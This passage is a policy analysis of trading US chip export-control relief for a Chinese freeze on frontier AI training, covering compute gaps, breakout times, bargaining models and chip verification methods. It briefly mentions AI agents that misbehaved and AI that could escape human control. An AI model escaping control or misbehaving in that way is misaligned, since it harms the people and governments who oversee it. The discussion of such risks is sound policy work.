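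Figures for arithmetic speed probably overstate the American advantage in running models. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's newest chip at 4-bit arithmetic, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the Huawei version built for generating answers. Epoch AI guesses that the Huawei chip costs about half as much, in which case the two offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's better software widens the gap in practice. Still, China's own chips would be more useful to it in a freeze than in a race, and American chips would add less.

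Relief could reduce American compute too. The Institute for Progress argues that while chip factories are sold out, every exported H200 reduces American computing power by more than it increases China's, because the same factory capacity could have made newer and faster chips for American customers. It thinks this was probably true of the first 250,000 H200s made for China. The argument is sound as long as the shortage lasts, but the loss is minor next to a fall in the gap from 17x to 5x. Those 250,000 chips equal about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output for 2026, though the newer chips Nvidia could have made instead would have provided more computing power. A freeze might also end the shortage, if developers stopped buying chips for ever larger training runs.

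### The cost if the freeze breaks

Extra Chinese compute would be most dangerous after a breakout. Breakout time, the time a country needs to finish a forbidden training run, is inversely proportional to its compute. If the United States could finish such a run in 30 days, China would need 30 days multiplied by the ratio of US to Chinese compute.

| Gap | China's time | American head start |
|---|---|---|
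| 17x | 510 days | 480 days |
| 5x | 150 days | 120 days |
| 3x | 90 days | 60 days |

Relief would shorten the American head start by 360 days if Chinese production stayed weak and by 60 days if production grew strongly. The larger loss would still leave 120 days, which may be enough to detect a breakout and respond. A 60-day head start would leave much less time for a slow inspection or an argument in Washington about what the evidence means.

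The table assumes that China keeps all of its compute after the freeze breaks. Imported chips would stay in China, but an American cloud company could cut off its Chinese customers the same day. Rented compute would therefore reduce the American lead about as much as imported chips while the freeze held, and much less if it broke. Memory would be the hardest to take back, because by then Huawei would have built it into finished processors.

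### What chip sales would earn

Washington could weigh the money from selling chips against these losses. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The same article cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the Chinese market could reach $67 billion by 2030. If American companies won half of that market and the US government took the 25 per cent it charges on the H200, the companies would sell $33.5 billion of chips a year and the government would collect about $8.4 billion.

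That is optimistic. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. According to the newsletter AI Central, Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China.

Much of the revenue from relief wouldn't be new. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else. Nvidia also already earns money on chips that smugglers later take to China, so some licensed sales would only replace those. The government's share would be new money, but $8.4 billion a year is too little to justify giving up two-thirds of the compute gap, though a freeze might justify it.

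Chinese firms' smaller budgets also limit how much of its lead the United States could lose. American firms invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese firms did in 2025, according to a Rhodium estimate reported by BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. If both countries paid the same prices and kept to those budgets, China would add about one chip for every ten the United States added, even with no controls. For the gap to fall to 5x or 3x, Chinese companies would have to get more computing power for their money or spend much more, which they might well do if they could buy better chips.

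### What the freeze itself would save or cost

A freeze would affect the American lead even if Washington did not ease its export controls. Parrack writes about pacing, not a freeze, and assumes that pacing would make AI safer. He argues that it would not leave the United States too weak against China, because the American lead in models is a matter of months while the lead in compute amounts to several years.

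He argues in part that developing AI more cautiously might not slow progress much. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving AI agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and could even be as fast overall as rushing. This is plausible for slower development but not for a freeze, because a developer that has stopped training frontier models can't make faster progress with them. At most, the freeze would spare the United States the damage from further incidents.

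His point about security applies better to a freeze. He says American labs are not on track to protect their models against a foreign state, so China could take much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or copying the methods behind it. A slowdown would give the labs time to fix this. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress slows China too, because Chinese companies have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A freeze would also give the labs time, and it would make their security matter more, because a model that nobody is allowed to surpass would be worth stealing for years.

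A freeze would also free up American chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that devotes 64 per cent of its compute to making models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. Larsen and Dean would cut the research share to 19 per cent, which would raise the customers' share to 51 per cent and let the company serve 2.7 times as much demand without buying more chips. Chinese companies could make the same switch, so the ratio between the two countries' capacity to serve customers wouldn't change much unless one of them had been spending a larger share on research. But the switch would help make up for the income American companies had expected from better models.

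Parrack also argues that the United States could keep up with Chinese research using little of its compute. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and China puts half a unit into research. The United States could match that and have 8.5 units left for everything else, against China's 0.5.

8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17

So the United States could do as much research as China and still run 17 times as much AI. (This figure is unrelated to the 17x in Rhodium's scenarios.) After relief, the same calculation gives 9 times as much at a compute gap of 5x and 5 times as much at a gap of 3x. If both countries kept to a freeze, neither would use much compute for frontier research, and the US advantage in running AI would equal the compute gap. By Parrack's reasoning, the United States would still have room to slow down after granting relief, but much less than before.

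He raises three objections to his own argument, and relief makes all of them more serious. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If the US had 17 times China's compute, split equally among five companies, each would have 3.4 times as much as all of China. At a gap of 5x, each would only equal China, and at 3x, a Chinese pool would be two-thirds larger than any of them. A freeze would forbid the training run that would use such a pool, so the danger would arise if China broke the freeze. Washington could order American companies to combine their compute, but it would have to do so quickly.

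Parrack also asks what happens if the United States slows down and the export controls fail. This is the hardest objection for anyone who wants to use his argument to support trading relief for a freeze, because the trade would loosen the controls on purpose. He thinks the United States has a large enough compute advantage to slow down, and relief would shrink that advantage. Unlike a failure of the controls, though, a trade would let Washington choose which chips to release and get a limit on Chinese training in return.

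The remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead to China. This would be less likely if both sides kept to a freeze than if the United States slowed down alone, but it could still happen because nobody can measure the lead precisely. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 6.5 months, while the Alibaba manager who spoke in June put it at 100 days.

If the United States fell behind, how quickly it could catch up would depend on the compute gap. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives a leading American lab 1.9 times the research speed, which implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. At that speed, a lab three months behind its Chinese rival would catch up in a little over three months. If relief cut the national gap from 9x to 5x, and the lab's own advantage fell in proportion, from 3.5x to 1.9x, its research would be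 about 1.4 times as fast as its rival's, and catching up would take seven or eight months. If the national gap fell to 3x, the lab would have barely more compute than its rival and would need about three years, unless it copied Chinese models the way Chinese companies now copy American ones.

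## Relief as payment or controls as pressure

Easing the controls could erase much of the US lead in compute, so American negotiators would want to know whether they could get a freeze without offering relief. They could instead threaten to tighten the controls. Most Americans who have written about chips and an AI slowdown would prefer to do that, or at least to keep the controls as they are.

### When each side would sign

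A government signs a deal only if it prefers the deal to what happens without one. Suppose each government scores the possible outcomes in points. China signs a freeze if

F(China) + b > N(China) − p

and the United States signs if

F(US) − c > N(US)

F is the value of a freeze that leaves the controls as they are, and N is the value of no deal, which means the race goes on. Relief raises the deal's value by b points for China and lowers it by c points for the United States. The last term, p, is the damage tighter controls would do to China if the talks failed.

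The scores in this table are invented. Relief is worth 15 points to China and costs the United States 10.

| Case | China: freeze / no deal | US: freeze / no deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington badly wants a freeze, no relief | 40 / 50 | 70 / 50 | China refuses |
| Washington badly wants a freeze, with relief | 55 / 50 | 60 / 50 | Both sign |
| Washington barely wants a freeze, no relief | 55 / 50 | 55 / 50 | Both sign |
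| Washington barely wants a freeze, with relief | 70 / 50 | 45 / 50 | The US refuses |

Easing export controls makes a deal possible if Washington badly wants a freeze and China is almost willing to accept one without relief. But if China would have signed anyway and Washington has little to gain from a freeze, including relief prevents a deal because Washington would give up more than it gains.

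Relief can produce a deal even if the United States loses as much from it as China gains. When Washington badly wants a freeze, any such relief worth between 10 and 20 points would be enough. This works because the freeze gives the two sides a combined 110 points instead of 100, presumably by making a disaster less likely.

A threat could also get China to sign. If tighter controls would take 15 points from China's no-deal outcome, leaving it at 35, China would do better by signing without relief, which gives it 40, and the United States would keep all 70 of its points. Going by the points alone, Washington should always threaten before it offers relief, but China has to believe the threat, and it can retaliate. Tighter controls might also make Washington more confident of winning the race, which would raise N(US) and make an American signature less likely.

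Washington may not want a freeze even on the terms in the table. Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that he prefers the race to a freeze, even one that doesn't require him to ease chip controls. Relief can't change that preference, because it only makes the deal worse for the United States. He would have to see the race as more dangerous before he wanted a freeze.

### Slowing down behind the controls

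Amodei has a plan that could begin without China's agreement. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says AI companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he warns, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He expects those projects to take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, to be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

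Export controls fit this plan because a longer lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety. Stan reports that the September essay therefore also called for Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. BIS restricted remote access two months later.

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire puts the American lead at eight months and says much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. By Amodei's rule, American companies could then slow down by another 10 to 16 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. But McGuire gives no calculation, and Gan's model of catching up suggests a much smaller effect because the follower can still copy the leader.

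Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Some people fear that caution would hand the lead to China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers them by saying the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

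Amodei has since sounded slightly more open to a halt. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined. But he doubted it would last, and preferred a mix of measures that included chip controls and limits on distillation.

This plan gives Beijing no reason to agree to a freeze. An editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Amodei's commercial interest gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss him, even though it doesn't make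 him wrong.

Bauschard's deeper objection is that Amodei fears AI could escape human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. If advanced AI might not obey anyone, an American lead is dangerous for much the same reason as a Chinese one, and offering China relief from export controls in exchange for a freeze on frontier AI looks better than trying to stay ahead of it.

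Amodei could fairly answer that he is asking for pacing, not a freeze, so he needs Chinese consent much less. Parrack suggests that the United States could put twice as much compute into research as China does and still extend its lead. If China spent half of its compute on research, the United States could double that amount with only one-ninth of its own compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and running models. But China would keep training better models.

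### Threatening to tighten the controls

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want a deal that binds both countries. Because they think China won't accept permanent second place, they argue that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling", in effect more pressure on China, to get that deal. Neither is a natural hawk. In March 2025, they called for international collaboration in response to China's advances in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, and they went further the next month in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*.

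A threat to tighten controls can get China to sign only if China expects them to tighten if it refuses and not to tighten if it agrees. Washington imposed the November rule on rented chips without publicly asking for anything, so China would have faced it even if it had cooperated on AI. Washington can still use the rule as leverage, but only if it is willing to ease the rule, in which case it is offering relief. The affiliates rule changed from pressure to relief in the same way in 2025.

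McGuire would tighten the controls first and negotiate later. In his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, he considers three ways to change Beijing's attitude:

- loosening the controls and hoping that China keeps its word
- waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis
- putting "maximum pressure" on China while holding talks about safety alone

He chooses pressure because he thinks China won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating. He argues that if China were far behind and saw American AI as a threat to its security, it would accept limits on itself in exchange for even modest limits on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models could help catch it cheating.

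Mark Beall, who was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, reached a similar view after meeting party advisers and heads of AI labs in China. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall, he proposes a "competition floor", below which the two countries would cooperate on a narrow set of dangers, such as AI weapons and AI that escapes control. They would compete without restraint above the floor, and the United States would tighten its export controls. He blames the failure of the 2024 talks in Geneva on a lack of American leverage.

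McGuire and Beall's own evidence raises doubts about using controls as pressure. McGuire says leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Beall mentioned US-Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." People who draw that lesson would probably trust an American proposal even less if the American lead had just doubled. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms talks at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side, according to the magazine article *MAD problem*.

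Pressure can also end talks. According to the same article, China broke off climate discussions in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. China responded to the affiliates rule within two weeks with sweeping new controls on rare earths. It did not retaliate after the November rule, but a negotiator couldn't count on the same restraint again.

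Some who distrust Beijing think it would sign an agreement without pressure. The National Institute for Public Policy says that China strongly favours international arms control on AI, partly because it knows it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat. If so, Washington could get a signature without threats or relief, but would have to worry about compliance. McGuire, by contrast, thinks China would resist any agreement that limits its AI. Beijing's response to the calls for pacing fits his view better, though those calls did not offer relief.

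McGuire's plan also depends on what Americans would do with a two-year lead. He expects Washington to build the lead and then use it in bargaining, which American leaders might do if they were frightened enough of their own AI. But a president who already rejects a slowdown because America is ahead would have even less reason to accept one with a larger lead, and the AI companies would have more to lose by stopping.

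### Paying for a freeze with relief

Few people argue publicly that Washington should ease chip controls in exchange for a freeze. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closer than most. After a visit to China, he argued in *The New York Times* that the controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk* (2026). He also argued for relief as part of a deal when he debated McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*. But an agreement on AI safety could be much weaker than a freeze.

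The case for payment therefore has to be pieced together from separate arguments. A freeze at today's levels would leave China behind in models while the controls kept it behind in chips, so Beijing needs some other reason to sign. Washington can grant relief without asking China to admit defeat. It can also choose the kinds of relief that Beijing values most relative to what America gives up, and withhold them until China has stopped training.

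McGuire objects that the United States would be helping China catch up and then hoping for the best. The Carnegie Endowment likewise opposes any "chips for safety" deal. This is a good objection to trading chips for promises nobody can check, but it is weaker against a freeze, which would stop frontier training in China and which inspectors could partly verify by monitoring large data centres. If inspectors couldn't tell whether China had stopped, though, the Carnegie Endowment's objection would apply in full.

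Merely offering relief could also weaken the controls. The Netherlands and Japan give up sales when they restrict chipmaking tools, and they have less reason to do so if they think Washington will trade the restrictions away. Companies that expect the controls to ease may keep their Chinese customers waiting instead of finding new ones. Washington would be left with these problems even if the talks failed.

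Washington might be able to offer China something other than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments sign a mostly one-sided agreement that lets China check that American companies are moving slowly. The agreement might also give China the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains.

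In a freeze at today's levels, money would be more useful to China than the previous generation of US models. The United States leads by only a few months, so those models might be little better than what Chinese companies already have. Money would add to China's chip supply less directly than export licences, but Congress would probably find it even harder to accept.

### Keeping chips out of safety talks

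Some advocates of cooperation would prefer not to link chips and safety. The Center for American Progress argues that both governments have selfish reasons to prevent a loss of control over AI, so they don't need to trust each other or settle their other disputes first. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders believe they can control their own companies and worry more about an American company releasing a model too soon under pressure from investors.

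If that is right, Washington can offer Beijing information about what American companies are doing, and some restraint on them, instead of chips. The think tank proposes starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack at which the Chinese side could ask questions. It also proposes that both countries publish their research on controlling AI. It thinks some American research would be worth publishing even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too.

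In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), Matt Sheehan calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. McGuire also wants to keep export controls off the agenda, but his reason is that he wants Washington to be free to tighten them during the talks.

Keeping chip controls separate from AI negotiations seems to work for small steps, such as the AI incident channel and the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but neither limited what China could train.

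A freeze would be much harder to separate from chips, because it would limit the models China builds while the controls limit the hardware it can run them on. American negotiators can leave chips off the agenda, but they can't stop China from raising them. By Beall's account, his Chinese contacts complained about export controls, then restrictions on remote compute, then entity listings, and only then asked to discuss managing risk. The Center for American Progress has a sensible plan for a first meeting, but if the talks turned to a freeze, American negotiators would need an answer to those complaints.

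### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell chips to China whether or not China signs an agreement. Townhall quotes him warning that if the United States gives up China's AI developers to a competitor, "it will be almost impossible to get it back". Nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China, according to the same article, and the tools they choose could become the standard elsewhere. Huang has an obvious financial interest in the policy, but people who don't sell chips have defended it too, including David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, who argued for keeping Chinese companies on American technology.

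The argument is that buying Nvidia chips ties Chinese companies to Nvidia's software and takes business away from Huawei, and that Washington can later threaten to cut those companies off.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds a concern about Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, where vast numbers of Huawei phones and other devices are already in use. If Huawei's AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, customers there might buy everything from Huawei. The commentary therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, but not the best. The Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) similarly argues that the American lead depends on whether the rest of the world keeps building on American technology.

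Beijing has already turned away most of the chips that Washington approved for sale. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concludes that American companies will no longer dominate China's chip market, because Chinese authorities haven't let domestic AI companies buy the approved chips. A policy that relies on China's dependence on American chips can't do much if the Chinese government won't allow that dependence.

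Keeping customers dependent also conflicts with using their dependence as leverage. A supplier has to look reliable to keep them dependent, but it has no leverage unless it is ready to cut them off. Washington's reversals over the H20 made it look like an unreliable supplier.

China's dependence on US chips might be more useful once a freeze is in place. Washington could keep allowing chip sales as long as China kept to the freeze, so Chinese companies would lose access if their government broke it. But Beijing would first have to accept that dependence, and it has shown little sign of wanting to.

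### Whether early relief throws leverage away

If Washington eases the controls before China agrees to anything, it improves China's position in a race as well as in a freeze. In the case where Washington badly wants a freeze, early relief raises the value of the freeze to China from 40 points to 55. But chips are probably worth more in a race, where China can use them to train better models, so suppose early relief raises China's no-deal outcome from 50 points to 70. The freeze was worth 10 points less to China than no deal and is now worth 15 less, and Washington has already given away what it meant to offer.

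On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler asked whether the partial lifting of chip controls was good or bad for humanity. A commenter who works on export control policy replied that China would agree to a pause only if the alternative was a race it was losing. The commenter said that a country gives up weapons as part of a treaty, not before the treaty exists. The commenter also thought that the controls had already done their diplomatic damage and that lifting them wouldn't win back China's trust.

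alesziegler answered that a deal takes both leverage and trust, and that the United States has plenty of leverage over China but very little of its trust. He also pointed out that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration was trying to use the controls to get a pause. He thinks lifting a hostile measure restores some trust, though less than never having imposed it. As an example, he says that asset prices partly recovered when Trump partly reversed his tariffs in 2025, even though investors knew he might change his mind again.

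Trust matters because China will discount any relief it isn't sure it will keep. If Beijing sees a 60 per cent chance that Washington will deliver relief worth 15 points, the offer is worth 9, which doesn't make up a 10-point shortfall. At 80 per cent it is worth 12, and China signs. More leverage doesn't raise Beijing's estimate of that chance, and can lower it if Washington gains the leverage by breaking what Beijing thought was a promise.

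The H200 is the clearest example of early relief. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the deal gave China access to important chips for little in return, and that China didn't want them. If China didn't want them, Washington gave up little leverage by licensing them. The licences also seem to have earned little trust, since Chinese customs blocked most of the shipments. The deal is a poor test of alesziegler's view, though, because Lutnick had openly described earlier sales as a way to keep China dependent.

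Washington can sometimes regain leverage, as it did with rented compute. Since the November rule, it can offer to restore access that China had been getting without making a concession. It couldn't take back memory or chipmaking tools as easily.

The claim is therefore right about relief that is large, unconditional and hard to reverse. It is much weaker for a small step that Washington can withdraw, such as a licence for rented chips that lasts a few months. If such a step persuaded Beijing that Washington keeps its word, it could add more to the value of the rest of the offer than it took away in leverage.

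### Whether pressure speeds self-reliance

Opponents of tighter controls often say that pressure makes China build its own chips faster. It has given China more reason to try. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to commit further to a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, the controls also pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Those researchers will keep what they learned whether Washington tightens or loosens the controls.

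China's increased effort hasn't yet closed the gap in chips. In testimony for the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) said that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, in large part because of US and allied export controls. Epoch AI's production figures for Huawei and Nvidia support that claim for now. The controls give Chinese companies a larger home market, but they keep out the chipmaking tools and memory those companies need to serve it.

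Opponents also have to show that relief would slow China's push for domestic chips, and the evidence for that is poor. Beijing kept promoting them when Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, so a few more licences probably wouldn't change its policy. Tighter controls may therefore add little to its determination, although they could still push private companies that would rather buy from Nvidia to work with Huawei.

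Over a longer period the claim is more plausible. AI Frontiers concludes that the controls have, on balance, slowed China's catch-up but are only postponing it. If so, relief will lose its value in negotiations, since Beijing won't offer concessions for access to tools and memory that Chinese companies can make themselves. Washington would then do better to trade the controls while China still needs what they block. If Feith is right and the gap keeps widening, relief will be worth more to Beijing in two years than it is now, and Washington can wait, provided AI doesn't become too dangerous in the meantime.

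## Which controls could be eased and on what conditions

Beijing seems to want chipmaking tools and memory more than finished chips, but those would be the hardest for Washington to take back if a freeze collapsed. Before offering any kind of relief, an American negotiator would want to know how quickly Washington could withdraw it, whether outsiders could check how China used it, and what China would still have once it was withdrawn.

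| Kind of relief | How fast Washington could withdraw it | Checking its use | What China keeps if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute in US-run data centres | Within hours | Operators already keep the records | Any models it trained, but no chips |
| Older chips, such as the H200 | New shipments stop at once | Needs inspectors or location checks | The chips, for several years |
| Chips suited to running models, such as the H20 | New shipments stop at once | The same, but misuse matters less | Chips that are slow at training |
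| Current chips, such as the B300 | New shipments stop at once | The same, though new designs could have built-in limits | The most training power per chip |
| High-bandwidth memory | New shipments stop at once, but stockpiles last | Inspectors must count it in Chinese factories | Finished processors and spare memory |
| Chipmaking tools | Sales and servicing stop at once, but factories keep running | The machines are easy to find, their output less so | Machines, know-how and future chips |
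| Removing companies from US lists | Days, once officials agree | Hard, because most of the goods are ordinary | Whatever the companies bought |

### Rented compute

An American company that rents chips to Chinese companies can cut them off the same day, and China never owns the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI chips as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. It rates cutting off customers as currently deployable because cloud companies already do it.

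Those companies also record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. If one job in 1,000 is a forbidden run, a 5 per cent error rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every real one. Checking only jobs that use thousands of chips for weeks would remove most of the false alarms.

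A customer who trains a model on rented chips can download and keep it. Washington could prevent this by letting Chinese companies use rented chips only to run existing models, which is most of what they would do in a freeze anyway. It would also have to stop them from renting elsewhere. Rhodium Group considers closing off smuggling routes and unregulated rentals a prerequisite for a coherent policy, whether Washington eases or tightens the controls.

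### Finished chips

The US government can block new chip shipments with very little paperwork. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter, and according to Rhodium Group, it still hadn't published a supporting rule three months later. But it can't recall chips that have already arrived, so the type of chip it allows matters a great deal.

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, going by their total processing performance (TPP) scores of about 2,370 and 15,800. But it has 83 per cent of the H200's memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running models. Nvidia lists 4.0 terabytes a second for the H20 and 4.8 for the H200.

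If the United States licensed 500,000 H200 chips and China later used them all for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, in violation of the freeze, the run would take 46 days at about half the chips' peak speed. The same number of H20s would take about 310 days. Before the violation, the H20s could have served roughly four-fifths as many users as the H200s. If the aim is to let China use AI without helping it break the freeze, chips like the H20 are a far better offer.

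But the two uses aren't fully separate. Developers now improve models partly by having them write and grade huge numbers of answers, and the H20 is well suited to the writing. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, a tenth of their limit for training new ones. Washington would need a similar limit, or H20s could help improve models that are supposed to be frozen.

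### Memory, tools and listed companies

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) becomes part of a Chinese processor soon after it arrives. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule on data centres doesn't cover HBM, so Washington would have to ease a separate control. Inspectors could check the memory's use by comparing deliveries with the number of processors leaving Chinese packaging plants. At eight stacks per Huawei processor, a plant that received a million stacks and reported 100,000 processors would have to account for the other 200,000. Some would have broken during assembly, but the plant could exaggerate the breakage to build up a secret stockpile.

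If the US eased controls on chipmaking tools, China could keep using them to make chips for years after a deal collapsed, and its engineers would keep what they had learned from them. Hidden tools are a smaller concern, because a lithography machine can be as big as a bus and inspectors could easily confirm where it was.

Washington has some leverage over chipmaking machines already in China. In 2025, Rhodium Group reported that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still service the equipment that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses to make advanced chips. Without spare parts and repairs, SMIC's output would gradually fall. Washington and its allies could therefore start by promising to let servicing continue, and only later consider selling new machines. Continued servicing would be worth less to Beijing than new machines, but Washington and its allies could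 withdraw it later.

Putting a company back on the Entity List requires only a notice in the Federal Register, but officials have to agree to publish it. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the listing had reportedly been delayed for months and was published only after the scandal over Jensen Huang and an alleged Chinese spy. A deal that relied on relisting would need to set a deadline for it, or a violation could go unanswered for months.

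### Ways to check compliance

Washington could tie relief from the controls to compliance with the freeze by licensing chips only for sites that inspectors could monitor. Several methods could help with monitoring, but most of those that would require the least trust don't exist yet.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | Misses smuggled chips |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Don't show what a chip is doing |
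| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Needs many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | New training methods need less communication |
| Meters that count a chip's operations | Needs research and development | Years before enough chips have them |
| Built-in off-switches | Needs research and development | Governments may refuse a foreign switch |

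A registry gives each chip an identity and tracks it from the factory until it is destroyed. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories can make advanced ones. Older chips are harder to track because smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues. The registry would also have to include Huawei's chips, so Chinese factories would have to disclose their records.

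Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. The chip's distance from the server, d, can be no more than

d = (c × t) ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive early. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

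American politicians are already arguing about these checks because of the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is one of three on chip security that could be added to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

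The bill might not lead to location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Inspections under a freeze would have to be random or at very short notice.

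Location checks can't tell apart two buildings in the same city, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. More importantly, a chip can be where it should be and still be used to train a forbidden model.

Inspectors could make large training runs harder by limiting the cables between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to its users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. This is probably the most useful method for an early deal, but it may not work for long. Start-ups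 have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, on computers spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections.

Building meters and off-switches into the chips would reduce the number of inspectors needed. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A two-year freeze starting now would end well before then. However, a secure processor added to existing chips might be ready for use in under two years.

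One design for an off-switch would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. This would work very well technically as a way to withdraw relief, but Chinese regulators have already objected to alleged backdoors in the H20 and would be unlikely to welcome a chip with a built-in off-switch. An off-switch that needed the consent of several governments might be easier to accept but also harder to use in an emergency.

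### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, including inspections, applied by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes applying the same principle to chips. A new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check that each country enforced them. Only countries that passed could import large numbers of the most advanced chips.

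The agreement would grow out of today's export controls in four phases:

1. The United States and its allies give every advanced chip an identity and set up a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors check at random. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
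3. New chips come with features such as location checks, limits on networking or a licence that needs regular renewal.
4. Members stop selling advanced chips in quantity to any country outside the agency.

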